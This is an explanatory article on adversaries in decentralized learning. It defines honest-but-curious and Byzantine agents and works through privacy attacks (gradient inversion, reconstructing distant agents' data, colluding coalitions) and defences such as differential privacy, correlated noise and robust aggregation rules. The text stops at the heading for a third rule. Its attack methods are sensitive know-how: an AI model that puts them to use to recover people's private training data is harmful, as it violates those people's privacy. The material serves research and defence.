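# Honest-but-curious and Byzantine adversaries in decentralized learning

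## What is decentralized learning, and what does a threat model specify?

Decentralized learning trains a machine-learning model across many participants, called agents, which keep their own data and exchange messages directly with some of the others. No central server collects the data or directs the training. An agent might be a phone, a hospital's computer or one machine in a data centre. Each agent holds its own copy of the model, improves it on its own data and sends it to a few other agents. Over many exchanges, the copies become nearly identical and reflect every agent's data.

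Many authors call decentralized learning "peer-to-peer", "fully decentralized" or "decentralized federated" learning. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) uses "decentralized" for any system whose data stay with the agents, with or without a server.

Agents in such a network have to trust each other a lot. An agent that receives a model may be able to infer something about the data used to train it, and researchers call an agent that tries to do this honest-but-curious. An agent may also send a false model, either deliberately or because it is malfunctioning, and researchers call this kind Byzantine. Most proofs about either kind depend on assumptions about the network and the adversary, so these need to be stated carefully.

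### The network and one round of training

Mathematically, the network is a graph whose nodes are the agents. An edge joins two agents, called neighbours, if they can send each other messages directly. Every agent has two neighbours in a ring and four in a torus (a square grid whose opposite sides join up), and in a complete graph all agents are neighbours. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) notes that designers typically choose a sparse graph, so that each agent has to talk to only a few others. An agent's contributions then reach distant agents through the ones in between, but only if the graph is connected, meaning that some path of edges leads from any agent to any other.

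Each agent i has a local dataset and a local model xᵢ. The model is a list of numbers, its parameters, which determine its predictions; a neural network may have millions of them. A loss function measures how badly a given list x fits the data, and fᵢ(x) stands for the average loss on agent i's own dataset. The n agents jointly look for the single x that makes the average of these losses as small as possible:

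f(x) = (1/n) · [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)]

The datasets may differ greatly, so the x that suits one agent best can suit the rest badly.

To improve its model, an agent computes a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter in xᵢ. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows, so moving the parameters a little way against the gradient lowers the loss. To save time, the agent estimates the gradient from a small random sample of its data. Training by many such small steps is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

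Control theorists had studied decentralized versions of SGD for years, mostly as a makeshift for networks that had no centre. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, gave the first analysis that identified conditions under which such a method could beat training with a central node. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, treat their algorithm as representative of the field and divide a round into three steps:

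1. Agent i computes a stochastic gradient gᵢ on its own data and takes a step of size η against it, which gives an intermediate model yᵢ = xᵢ − η·gᵢ.
2. It sends yᵢ to all its neighbours and receives their intermediate models.
3. It replaces its local model by a weighted average of what it now has: new xᵢ = the sum of wᵢⱼ·yⱼ over itself and its neighbours j.

The mixing weight wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's model, and it is zero when the two are not neighbours. Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*, require each weight to lie between 0 and 1, each agent's weights to sum to one, and wᵢⱼ to equal wⱼᵢ. Because of this symmetry, the weights that each agent's model receives across all the averages, including its own, also sum to one. The averaging step therefore leaves the mean over the whole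 network unchanged and only reduces the disagreement around it. A common recipe sets wᵢⱼ for neighbours to 1/(d + 1), where d is the larger of the two agents' neighbour counts, and lets each agent keep the remaining weight for its own model.

How quickly the disagreement shrinks depends on the graph. Koloskova and colleagues measure this with a number p, such that one averaging step cuts the summed squared distance of the local models from their mean by at least a fraction p in expectation. For n nodes, p is 1 for a complete graph, of order 1/n for a torus and of order 1/n² for a ring, so disagreement shrinks very slowly on a large ring. One remedy is to average several times after each gradient step. *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps* (2025) analyses this variant ("gossip" means repeated averaging between neighbours).

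Slow mixing also means that agents influence each other unequally. Pasquini and colleagues consider five agents in a line, each of which averages its own model and its neighbours' with equal weights. An update from one end passes through three agents that each average three models, then reaches the last agent, which averages two, so it arrives with a weight of 1/54. With a constant step size η, the simple algorithm also only gets near the exact optimum, as Liu and colleagues note, and how near depends on η.

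### The contrast with a central server

Federated learning also keeps the data with the agents, but it relies on a central server. In each round the server sends out the current global model, the agents train it on their own data and return their updates, and the server averages these into the next global model. In the basic protocol the server sees every update, while the agents see only the average. Decentralized learning has no global model during training and no single place where all updates arrive; each agent sees its neighbours' individual models and does its own averaging. Lian and colleagues wanted to remove the server because its traffic grows with the number of agents, making it a bottleneck, whereas an agent's traffic grows only with the number of its neighbours. In their experiments, on up to 112 graphics processors, the decentralized method ran up to ten times as fast as a centralized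 one on slow networks. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) adds the political reason that whoever operates the server also controls the training objective, the model's architecture and the rule for combining updates. Avent and colleagues observe that somebody still has to choose these things without a server. Pasquini and colleagues point out that federated averaging is functionally equivalent to decentralized SGD on a complete graph if every agent takes part in every round and computes one gradient step each time. The difference that matters for security is who sees the inputs and who computes the average.

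### Five agents with one number each

A small example makes this easier to follow. Five agents, A to E, form a complete graph, and the model of each is a single number. After the gradient step of some round they hold these values:

| Agent | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.05 |

Agent A might have reached 1.0 by starting the round at 0.8 and drawing the record 1.2 from its data. If its loss is half the squared difference between model and record, the gradient is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and a gradient descent step with step size 0.5 moves the model to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0.

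Now every agent sends its number to the other four. Each has four neighbours, so the recipe above gives every model a weight of 1/5, and each agent computes (1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 1.05)/5 = 1.05. All five agree after one exchange. *Enhancing Parallelism in Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that this is true of complete graphs in general. If the same agents had formed a ring in alphabetical order, with weights of 1/3, they would have ended the round at about 1.05, 1.0, 1.067, 1.05 and 1.083. The mean would still be 1.05, and the gap between the highest and lowest models would have fallen from 0.3 to about 0.08.

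In the complete graph, A receives each of the other four numbers. With a central server, it would receive only the average, 1.05, from which it could calculate that the other four add up to 4.25.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the attackers that a system should withstand. Without one, the claim that a system is "private" or "robust" has no definite meaning, because any defence fails against a strong enough adversary. For example, Avent and colleagues describe a privacy guarantee that holds in full if the adversary controls at most a certain fraction of the participants, and only in a weaker form above that fraction.

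NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model for a network of agents must specify those goals, capabilities and knowledge, as well as how many agents the adversary controls, whether those agents collude, and which property the system has to protect.

The adversary's goal is to violate the protected property, but the property needs the more exact wording. "Privacy" can mean that nobody can tell whether one particular record was in an agent's dataset, which is what Jalil Piran, Zhou and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy*. Touat and colleagues make a stronger promise, to protect everything that one agent holds. For correctness, the average loss over all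 agents is not a sensible target if some agents lie, since nobody can check what data the liars have or whether they have any. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, therefore ask only for a model that does well on average over the agents that follow the protocol.

The main distinction in what an adversary may do is between reading and interfering. In a decentralized network, an interfering agent can send each of its neighbours a different model, and El Mrini and colleagues allow for this. A participant in federated learning cannot, because it sends one update to one recipient, the server, in each round.

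Assumptions about what the adversary knows vary widely. El Mrini and colleagues assume an omniscient adversary, which knows every honest agent's update, which agents communicate with each other, and how they combine what they receive. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so that a defence that survives it does not depend on secrecy. For privacy, small differences in knowledge can matter. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) studies networks where cryptography hides the individual models, so that each agent sees only a combination of its neighbours' models. If curious agents know exactly which neighbours contributed to each combination, they can share this information to reconstruct the local structure of the graph, and then work out whose parameters each combination contains. The same threat model also covers agents that cannot identify their neighbours and agents that do not know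 how many they have.

A threat model usually sets an upper bound on the number of adversarial agents. El Mrini and colleagues assume that fewer than half of all agents are adversarial, and Touat and colleagues assume fewer than a quarter. In a sparse graph, a bound on the total guarantees little, because the adversaries' positions also matter. Four Byzantine agents in a torus of a hundred are a small minority of the network, but they may be all of one agent's neighbours. El Mrini and colleagues address this by having each agent fetch models from a fresh random sample of peers in every round. If the sample is large enough, with high probability Byzantine agents never supply half of the models that any agent combines.

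Collusion is the easiest part of a threat model to get wrong, because colluding agents can learn more than an adversary who sees every model sent between agents. Jalil Piran and colleagues assume an adversary of the latter kind and exclude collusion. Their agents pass one model around a ring, and each adds only as much random noise as the model still needs to hide individual records. If the agent just before the victim tells the agent just after it what noise it added, the second agent can subtract that noise, which leaves less to hide the victim's records. Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, allow all curious agents to collude and treat this as equivalent to an outsider who reads every message. That is reasonable in their system because each agent adds its full share of noise without relying on anyone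 else's.

With these items in place the two adversaries are quickly defined. An honest-but-curious agent follows the protocol exactly but tries to infer other agents' private data from what it sees. A Byzantine agent may send arbitrary messages, from malice or because of a fault. (Cryptographers speak of semi-honest or passive parties and of malicious or active ones.) An agent that follows the protocol, curious or not, is non-Byzantine. The usual assumptions about the two are these:

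| | Honest-but-curious agent | Byzantine agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn other agents' private data | Bias or wreck the training; a merely faulty agent has no goal |
| What it may do | Follow the protocol; keep and analyse whatever it receives | Send anything, including different models to different neighbours |
| What it knows | Its own data and random choices and the messages it receives; sometimes the graph | Often everything, including the other agents' models |
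| How many | Any number, sometimes all agents | At most a fixed number or share, whose identities the others do not know |
| Collusion | Varies: none, or a coalition that pools what its members see | Usually full coordination |
| Protected property | Privacy of the agents' data | Quality of the model that the non-Byzantine agents learn |

Some papers differ from these entries. For example, Touat and colleagues consider a single adversary that attacks privacy and correctness together. However, it must choose which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts, and it lacks the computing power to break encryption.

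## What is an honest-but-curious agent, and what can it learn from its neighbours?

The honest-but-curious agent comes from cryptography, and more exactly from secure multiparty computation, a family of protocols that let several parties compute a joint result while hiding their individual inputs. Such a protocol is secure against a semi-honest party if that party learns nothing beyond what its own input and the agreed result already reveal. (Cryptographers make "nothing beyond" precise with a simulation argument.)

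That definition permits any leak that comes from the result itself, which is a problem for learning because agents produce new results in every round. Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2023), in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, give an example with three private numbers. A protocol that reveals only sums may safely reveal any one of p + q, q + r and p + r, but anyone who obtains all three sums can solve for p, q and r. Researchers in decentralized learning therefore ask what an agent can infer from everything it sees over a whole run.

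### Views and private data

An agent's view is everything it sees in a run: its own data, its random choices and the messages it receives. In unprotected decentralized SGD, this includes every neighbour's intermediate model in every round. A coalition's view consists of the views of all its members. El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, assume that colluding agents share everything they know, even if no edge joins them. The paper also assumes that the attackers know the graph and the mixing weights, which El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet consider realistic in settings such as social networks.

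Authors disagree more about what counts as private. Liu and colleagues list three kinds of attack: inferring an attribute of the data, inferring whether a given record was in the dataset (membership inference), and reconstructing the data. Ye and colleagues protect the stochastic gradients, because the attacks that recover raw records start from them. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (Rodio, Chen and Larsson, 2025) aims to hide whether an agent took part at all, and with that the agent's entire dataset. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (2026) uses a weaker definition, under which the learning agent's sample is private if a curious agent cannot determine it uniquely. This definition would still be met if an attacker narrowed a patient's age to 61 or 62.

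Ye and colleagues can treat full collusion as equivalent to an eavesdropper on every link because both adversaries see the same messages. When every agent except one victim colludes, all of the victim's neighbours are in the coalition, so it holds every message the victim sent as well as those its members sent each other. The coalition also knows its members' data and random noise, but these reveal nothing about the victim's noise if the victim drew it independently. A proof that treats every message as public therefore covers both adversaries.

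The equivalence doesn't hold if the agents encrypt their links, as *Generalizing Differentially Private Decentralized Deep Learning with Multi-Agent Consensus* (Bayrooti, Gao and Prorok, 2023) assumes. Encryption stops outsiders from reading anything useful without reducing what insiders can read. The equivalence also fails if agents rely on noise that others know, as in Jalil Piran and colleagues' ring.

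### Recovering one number

Suppose that the five agents in the complete graph have just averaged their models, so that all of them hold 1.05, and that the step size is now 0.1. Agent A takes a gradient step on a single private record a and sends 1.00. Agent E knows where A started, because every agent started there, so it can apply the update rule backwards:

1.00 = 1.05 − 0.1 · g, so g = 0.5

With the same loss as before, the gradient is x − a, so E solves 1.05 − a = 0.5 and gets a = 0.55. E has followed the protocol throughout, and A cannot tell that E has learned this value.

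If A had averaged its gradient over two records, E would have learned only their mean. The task would also be harder on a ring, where A's starting model is the average of the models that A, B and E sent in the previous round. E never sees B's model, so it cannot tell a large gradient from a different starting point. But if B colludes and tells E that it sent 1.10, E can compute A's starting model as (1.00 + 1.10 + 1.05)/3 = 1.05 and continue as before.

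### Gradient inversion on real models

A curious agent can recover data just as easily from some larger models. One example is logistic regression with several classes, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias. For one record, the gradient for the weights of class k is the input multiplied by pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of the class, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient for the bias of class k is pₖ − yₖ itself, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input exactly.

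Deeper networks require a search, called gradient inversion. An attacker who holds the gradient g of a private record proceeds as follows:

1. It makes up a dummy record, for instance an image of random pixels.
2. It computes the gradient that the model would have produced on the dummy record.
3. It measures how far this gradient is from g, either by ordinary distance or by the angle between the two.
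4. It changes the dummy record a little so that the mismatch shrinks, and returns to step 2.

If the mismatch becomes small enough, the dummy record often looks like the private one. Researchers developed these attacks for federated learning, where the curious party is the server. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) describes a server that observes the participants' weight updates, knows the model's architecture and the randomness used in training, and can then reconstruct the input exactly. It cautions that the published attacks assume training without privacy noise. Gradients averaged over many records, or updates that combine several local steps, are also harder to invert, although specialised attacks exist for both.

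In decentralized learning, the attacker must first obtain an individual gradient. This is easy for a neighbour in a complete graph, but it might seem impossible for a distant agent, which receives only information that has been averaged many times.

### Reconstructing the data of distant agents

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet showed that this expectation is wrong. They first considered averaging without training. For example, three agents in a line, A, B and C, might have private values a, b and c, with B giving equal weight to all three values. In the first round, B sends b to A. In the second, it sends (a + b + c)/3. A already knows a and b, so it can work out c, although C has never sent it anything.

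The general attack works the same way. Every message is a linear equation in the agents' private values. After t rounds of averaging, its coefficients are a row of Wᵗ, where W is the matrix of mixing weights. The attackers collect the coefficients in a "knowledge matrix" K and the values they received in a list Y, then solve K·X = Y for the private values X by ordinary elimination. This recovers some agents' values exactly. For the rest, the attackers may be left with equations that link several unknown values. Since K depends only on the graph and the weights, anyone who knows both can calculate before training starts which agents an attacker at a given position will expose. A designer could use this to audit a network.

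The attack is harder during training because the gradients change in every round and each message adds new unknowns. To handle this, El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet assume that each agent's gradient is a constant part plus random fluctuations. The attackers subtract their own contributions from the messages, estimate the constant parts by least squares, and pass the results to an existing gradient inversion attack.

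The hardest test used a line of 31 agents with a single attacker at one end. With logistic regression on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the attacker obtained informative reconstructions from agents up to 28 steps away. With a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the reconstructions were accurate up to 26 steps away. In tests of the averaging attack on random graphs and networks of Facebook friends, one attacker could often expose many agents beyond its own neighbours. The attacker's number of neighbours was the best predictor of its success, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

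The conditions favoured the attacker. Each agent had only one record, and the learning rate in the MNIST test was 10⁻⁶, far below the usual rate for training such a network. The attack needs a small rate because it relies on gradients that barely change. For the photographs, the attack also started when the model was already close to convergence. These results show that distance alone does not protect data, but not how much an attacker would recover from ordinary training with large batches.

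Some otherwise useful design choices help the attacker. Averaging several times after each gradient step speeds up agreement on sparse graphs, but it also gives the attacker several messages about the same gradients. A graph that changes over time can bring the attacker into direct contact with more agents, so giving agents new random neighbours in every round, which helps against Byzantine agents, may also help curious ones.

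Agents can sometimes reconstruct a neighbour's private value even when cryptography shows them only combinations of their neighbours' values. In simulations by Dekker and colleagues, three colluding agents with 15 neighbours between them recovered at least one neighbour's private value in 11.0% of cases, after an average of 8.8 sums each. The size of the rest of the network made no difference. Dekker and colleagues also proved that if the shortest cycle in the graph has length 2k, fewer than k colluders can never recover a value exactly, so exact recovery is impossible in a graph without cycles. The proof assumes that the colluders know nothing about the data beyond the sums, and that each colluder has either no honest neighbours or at least two.

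In Dekker and colleagues' attack, the colluders know which agents contributed to each sum. *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, from September 2026, shows that colluding agents can succeed even when both the models and the weights in each combination are hidden. Each combination uses the same hidden weights for every parameter, so each of a model's many parameters gives the attackers another equation with the same coefficients. Recovering the models is then a version of the hidden subset sum problem, which is to find unknown numbers, and which of them were added together, from their sums. The problem is hard in general, but in a sparse graph each combination contains few models, and the attackers can solve it with lattice reduction, a standard code-breaking technique for finding short integer combinations of vectors.

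In the first round, the attackers recover the agents' updates, because all agents begin with the same model and the attackers can subtract it. In later rounds, they recover the agents' intermediate models. The attack worked on image, tabular and text data, and the recovered updates were good enough for gradient inversion.

Another possible defence is for agents to send only some of their parameters in each round, as in *Decentralized Federated Learning by Partial Message Exchange* (2026). The paper proves a lower bound on the reconstruction error of a passive observer who sees which parameters an agent sends and their values.

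### Differential privacy

A successful attack proves that a system leaks, but a failed one proves little, since a better attack may come along. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attack. Let M(D) stand for everything the adversary observes when the agents' data are D. It is random because the agents add noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring collections of data D and D′ and every set S of possible observations,

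Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose δ is 0 and the adversary initially thinks D and D′ are equally likely. With ε = 1, any observation is at most 2.7 times as likely under one as under the other, so the adversary can become at most 73% sure which is true. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which on its own guarantees almost nothing. A nonzero δ allows for a small probability of failure, and 10⁻⁵ is a common choice.

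The guarantee's protection depends on which datasets count as "neighbouring". Bayrooti and colleagues use sample-level privacy, where D and D′ differ in one record. Rodio and colleagues use user-level, or agent-level, privacy, where D and D′ differ in one agent's whole dataset, so the same ε gives much stronger protection. Under sample-level privacy, a hospital with a thousand cases of a rare disease might hide each patient but still reveal that it treats the disease. Dekker and colleagues warn that noise calibrated to single records may also leave agents vulnerable to inversion attacks.

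Other privacy definitions also need careful reading. In Zhou, Xue and Chen (2026), *Differentially Private Perturbed Push-Sum Protocol and Its Application in Non-Convex Optimization*, the neighbouring inputs are queries for the parameters of different agents, so the guarantee covers an agent's shared parameters and not its individual records. *Compressed Distributed Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Differential Privacy* (Xie, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adds no separate noise and relies on randomly compressed messages for sample-level privacy with ε = 0. The strength of that guarantee depends entirely on δ. A system that published a record outright with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would also satisfy the definition.

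### Local noise and its cost

Agents in a decentralized network usually achieve differential privacy by adding noise locally, before they send anything. Each agent first clips its gradient, which means shortening it to a threshold length C if it is longer. Two clipped gradients can therefore differ by at most 2C, whatever data they come from. The agent then adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each number in the gradient, takes its step and sends the result.

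Training lasts many rounds, and each round leaks a little more. Researchers usually keep track of the total with Rényi differential privacy. It measures the difference between two probability distributions P and Q by the Rényi divergence of order α, for some α above 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

Here E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q. M satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi differential privacy if this divergence between M(D) and M(D′) is at most ε for all neighbouring D and D′. This definition is useful because the values of ε for successive rounds add up. Adding log(1/δ)/(α − 1) to the total gives the ε of an ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy guarantee.

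One clipped and noisy gradient satisfies the Rényi definition with ε = 2αC²/σ². Summing over T rounds, converting, and choosing the best α gives the bound that Rodio and colleagues' theorem yields for independent noise:

ε = 2C²T/σ² + (2C/σ) · √(2T · log(1/δ))

Suppose agent A, whose gradient was 0.5, wants ε = 1 for a single round, with C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 9.8, roughly twenty times the gradient. After multiplication by the step size of 0.1, the noise in A's message has a standard deviation of about 0.98. E receives 1.00 plus or minus about 1, and learns very little about A's record. But the average of all five models still contains noise with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the agents learn very little as well. Keeping the same ε over a hundred rounds would require ten times as much noise.

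Larger networks do better because averaging over n agents divides the noise's standard deviation by √n. But local noise still reduces accuracy more than central differential privacy, which protects only the final model. Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues (2024) note in *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* that for strongly convex problems (roughly, those with a bowl-shaped loss), the best achievable mean squared error is n times larger with local privacy. Central privacy needs much less noise to hide an agent's influence because each agent contributes only 1/n of the average, whereas it fully determines its own gradient.

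Local differential privacy is also pessimistic because it assumes that the adversary sees every message. Network differential privacy counts only the messages that a given curious agent sees. In *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025) express the adversary's knowledge under either assumption as AG + BZ, where G contains all the gradients, Z contains all the noise, and the matrices A and B describe how the gradients and noise combine in what the adversary sees. If the adversary already knows a gradient or noise term, they set its column in A or B to zero.

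They used this formula to recalculate the privacy of an existing algorithm on four kinds of graph. The older analysis had found no advantage over local privacy for agents up to two steps apart. The new bounds on the leakage were up to ten times lower at those distances, and at least a hundred times lower from three steps onwards. So distance protects data when noise is added along the way, although 28 steps were not enough on El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet's line graph, which had no noise. But the benefit shrinks if a distant attacker has an accomplice next to the victim.

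### Correlated noise against a coalition

Correlated noise is meant to give the privacy of local noise with less loss of accuracy. In Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, DECOR, each pair of neighbours shares a secret seed for a random number generator. In every round, both use the seed to generate the same random numbers, one per parameter. One agent adds them to its gradient and the other subtracts them. These numbers hide the individual messages and cancel partly or completely when the agents average their models. Each agent also adds a smaller amount of independent noise, which remains in the average and protects it.

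Allouah and colleagues tested DECOR with 16 agents on MNIST. On a ring, its accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of central privacy, while the accuracy of ordinary local noise was almost ten points below at the strictest setting. The adversary was an outside eavesdropper who knew none of the seeds.

Curious agents are more dangerous than an eavesdropper in this system, because each knows the seeds it shares with its neighbours. Allouah and colleagues rank four adversaries from weakest to strongest: the eavesdropper, single curious agents, coalitions of limited size, and a coalition of everyone except the victim. This last coalition can subtract all the shared noise, leaving only the small independent part. A single curious agent can do the same if it is the victim's only neighbour, so the guarantee against non-colluding agents requires that the graph stay connected when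 any one agent is removed.

*Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (2024) avoids shared secrets. An agent sends each neighbour a different noisy version of its model, with the noise designed to sum to zero across the versions. Rodio and colleagues consider such noise suitable against curious neighbours but ineffective against an outside eavesdropper, who can collect all the versions. Neighbours who pool their messages can also collect them.

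Rodio and colleagues state the guarantee against coalitions explicitly. They draw all agents' noise from one joint Gaussian distribution, and choose its covariance matrix R (the table of variances and of correlations between agents) so that as much noise as possible cancels for the given mixing weights. In the basic version of their algorithm, every agent generates the noise from a single common seed. This works against outsiders, but any curious agent could regenerate everybody's noise and subtract it. For protection against curious agents, they therefore divide the correlated noise into several parts, each with its own seed, and give each seed only to some of the agents. Every agent also adds independent noise of its own. The privacy condition for a coalition I then takes three steps:

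1. Remove every part of the correlated noise whose seed a member of I knows.
2. Add the covariances of the remaining parts to that of the independent noise, and call the result R(I).
3. For every agent i outside the coalition, require that the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of R(I) be at most ε²/(16C²T · log(1/δ)).

This diagonal entry equals one divided by the variance of agent i's unknown noise when all the other agents' unknown noise is fixed. The condition therefore ensures that enough uncertainty about agent i's noise remains even in the worst case, and it must hold for every coalition of up to q agents. Setting q to 0 covers an eavesdropper, 1 covers curious agents that do not collude, and n − 1 covers full collusion, where only independent local noise helps.

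The method finds the least harmful noise that meets all these conditions, but there can be many conditions, since 20 agents can form 184,756 different coalitions of ten. Rodio and colleagues ran their training experiments with 20 agents and q = 0, so their results do not show how much protection against a coalition would reduce accuracy. They varied ε between 3 and 40, and fixed it at 10 when they compared graphs. These are loose guarantees, even though they cover an agent's whole dataset.

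Agents can also correlate their noise over time instead of with each other. In MAFALDA-SGD, which Bellet and colleagues designed with their formula, each agent chooses its noise in one round based on the noise it added in earlier rounds. No agent depends on another's secret, so the guarantee holds even under full collusion. In a test predicting house prices over a network of Facebook friends, its test loss was on average 31% lower than that of existing private methods at the same ε, and it needed half the ε to reach a given loss.

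### Agents that deviate to learn more

By definition, an honest-but-curious agent never changes what it sends to learn more. Bayrooti and colleagues assume that all agents communicate their true values, and call their threat model a necessary first step towards stronger ones. Dekker and colleagues concede that ruling out all active malice is a "strenuous assumption in practice". An agent that wants its neighbours' data has little reason to follow the protocol if breaking it would reveal more. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) studies attackers who reconstruct data by sending malicious updates.

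## What is a Byzantine agent, and how far can its influence be limited?

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals might be traitors, and a traitor can do anything, such as telling one colleague to attack and another to retreat.

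Lamport and colleagues were writing about computers with faulty components. In one of their examples, a faulty component puts a weak signal on a wire, and one processor reads it as 0 while another reads it as 1. The component has then sent conflicting messages without anyone intending harm. They separated random malfunction from "malicious intelligence" only when they discussed digital signatures, because a broken processor can forge a signature only by luck, whereas a person can try to break the code. Touat and colleagues also count both kinds as Byzantine, from agents that fail to respond to agents that deliberately craft harmful updates. A defence against arbitrary messages covers all of these agents, whatever the cause of their misbehaviour.

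With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Suppose there are three generals, and the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same limit holds even if the generals only need to agree approximately, for example by attacking within ten minutes of each other. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit, because a lieutenant can then no longer misreport an order. But a harmful model can still have a valid signature, so learning agents also need to limit the effect of bad values.

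### The Byzantine model in learning

In decentralized learning, a Byzantine agent can send different false models to different neighbours, just as a traitor gives conflicting orders. Control theorists often reserve "malicious" for an agent that sends everyone the same false message. In *Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that attackers are omniscient and can change their attack at any time.

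"Arbitrary" applies only to what a Byzantine agent itself sends. Hu and colleagues rule out tampering with how other agents update their models. For unsigned messages, Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives intact and that its receiver knows who sent it. If receivers didn't know the sender, one Byzantine agent could pose as ten different neighbours, and a bound on the number of Byzantine agents would do little to limit their influence.

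The attackers' positions matter in a sparse graph, so authors usually apply this bound to the number of Byzantine neighbours each agent has, or to those neighbours' combined mixing weight. They also require the non-Byzantine agents to form a connected graph on their own. Otherwise, Byzantine agents could cut one part of the network off from another, and the parts would learn separate models.

If R is the set of non-Byzantine agents and |R| their number, the objective without the Byzantine agents' data is to minimise

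f_R(x) = (1/|R|) · [sum of fᵢ(x) over all agents i in R]

A hospital with a failing network card may have excellent data, but an algorithm can meet the objective perfectly without learning anything from that data.

### One liar among five agents

The five agents in the complete graph again have models of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.05 after the gradient step, but E is now Byzantine and sends 100 instead of 1.05. The other four average the five values and get (1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 100)/5 = 20.84, although the mean of their own models is 1.05. E could make them get any other average x by sending 5x − 4.2.

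The median of the five numbers is 1.1. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest also gives (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2)/3 = 1.1. Both would still be 1.1 if E sent a million.

With a central server, all agents would continue from the same 1.1. Without one, E can send 100 to A and C, and −100 to B and D. A and C still get 1.1, but B and D drop −100 and 1.2 and get (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 = 1.0. The median gives the same two values, so under either rule E can make A and C continue from a different value than B and D.

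If the agents average again and E repeats its attack, the trimmed mean moves A and C to 1.067 and B and D to 1.033, so the gap shrinks to a third of its size. With the median, A and C see 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 100, so they stay at 1.1. B and D stay at 1.0, and the gap can last forever. In training, every new gradient step can also pull the agents apart again.

The median can fail even without an attacker. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, describe six honest agents in two groups of three. Each agent is a neighbour of the other two in its own group and of two in the other group. Agents in the same group hold the same value, but the two groups hold different values. Each agent therefore sees three copies of its own value and two of the other, so it takes the median and keeps its own value, and the groups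 never agree. Wu and colleagues found the same flaw in two other rules that work well with a server: the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the models, and Krum, which selects the model closest to the models nearest to it.

### Three robust aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule replaces the weighted average at the end of each round. Ye and colleagues compare three that are common in decentralized learning. The first is the trimmed mean, in a version where an agent always keeps its own model:

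1. For each parameter separately, the agent sorts the values it received from its neighbours.
2. It discards the q largest and the q smallest, where q is its estimate of how many of its neighbours are Byzantine.
3. It averages the remaining values and its own.

In the example, this version also gives A 1.1 and B 1.0. Ye and colleagues' analysis applies only if each agent has at least as many non-Byzantine neighbours as Byzantine ones. The agent trims each parameter separately, so it may combine the first parameter of one neighbour with the second of another. Separate trimming also makes the error bound worse for larger models, up to a limit set by the number of neighbours.

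In self-centred clipping, also known as ClippedGossip, an agent discards nothing but limits how far each neighbour can pull it:

1. The agent subtracts its own model from each model it received.
2. If a difference is longer than a threshold τ, the agent shortens it to length τ and keeps its direction.
3. It multiplies each difference by the neighbour's mixing weight and adds the results to its own model.

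Let τ be 0.2 and every weight 1/5. The differences for A are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 99, and A cuts the last one to 0.2. A then moves by 0.4/5 to 1.08. B, to which E sent −100, moves to 1.02. In one round, a Byzantine neighbour can move an agent by at most the neighbour's weight times τ. A smaller τ limits attackers more but also slows agreement among honest agents. The threshold that the theory recommends depends on which neighbours are Byzantine, so no agent can compute it. Wu and colleagues note that people often use a constant instead.

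Wu and colleagues proposed the third rule, iterative outlier scissor (IOS):

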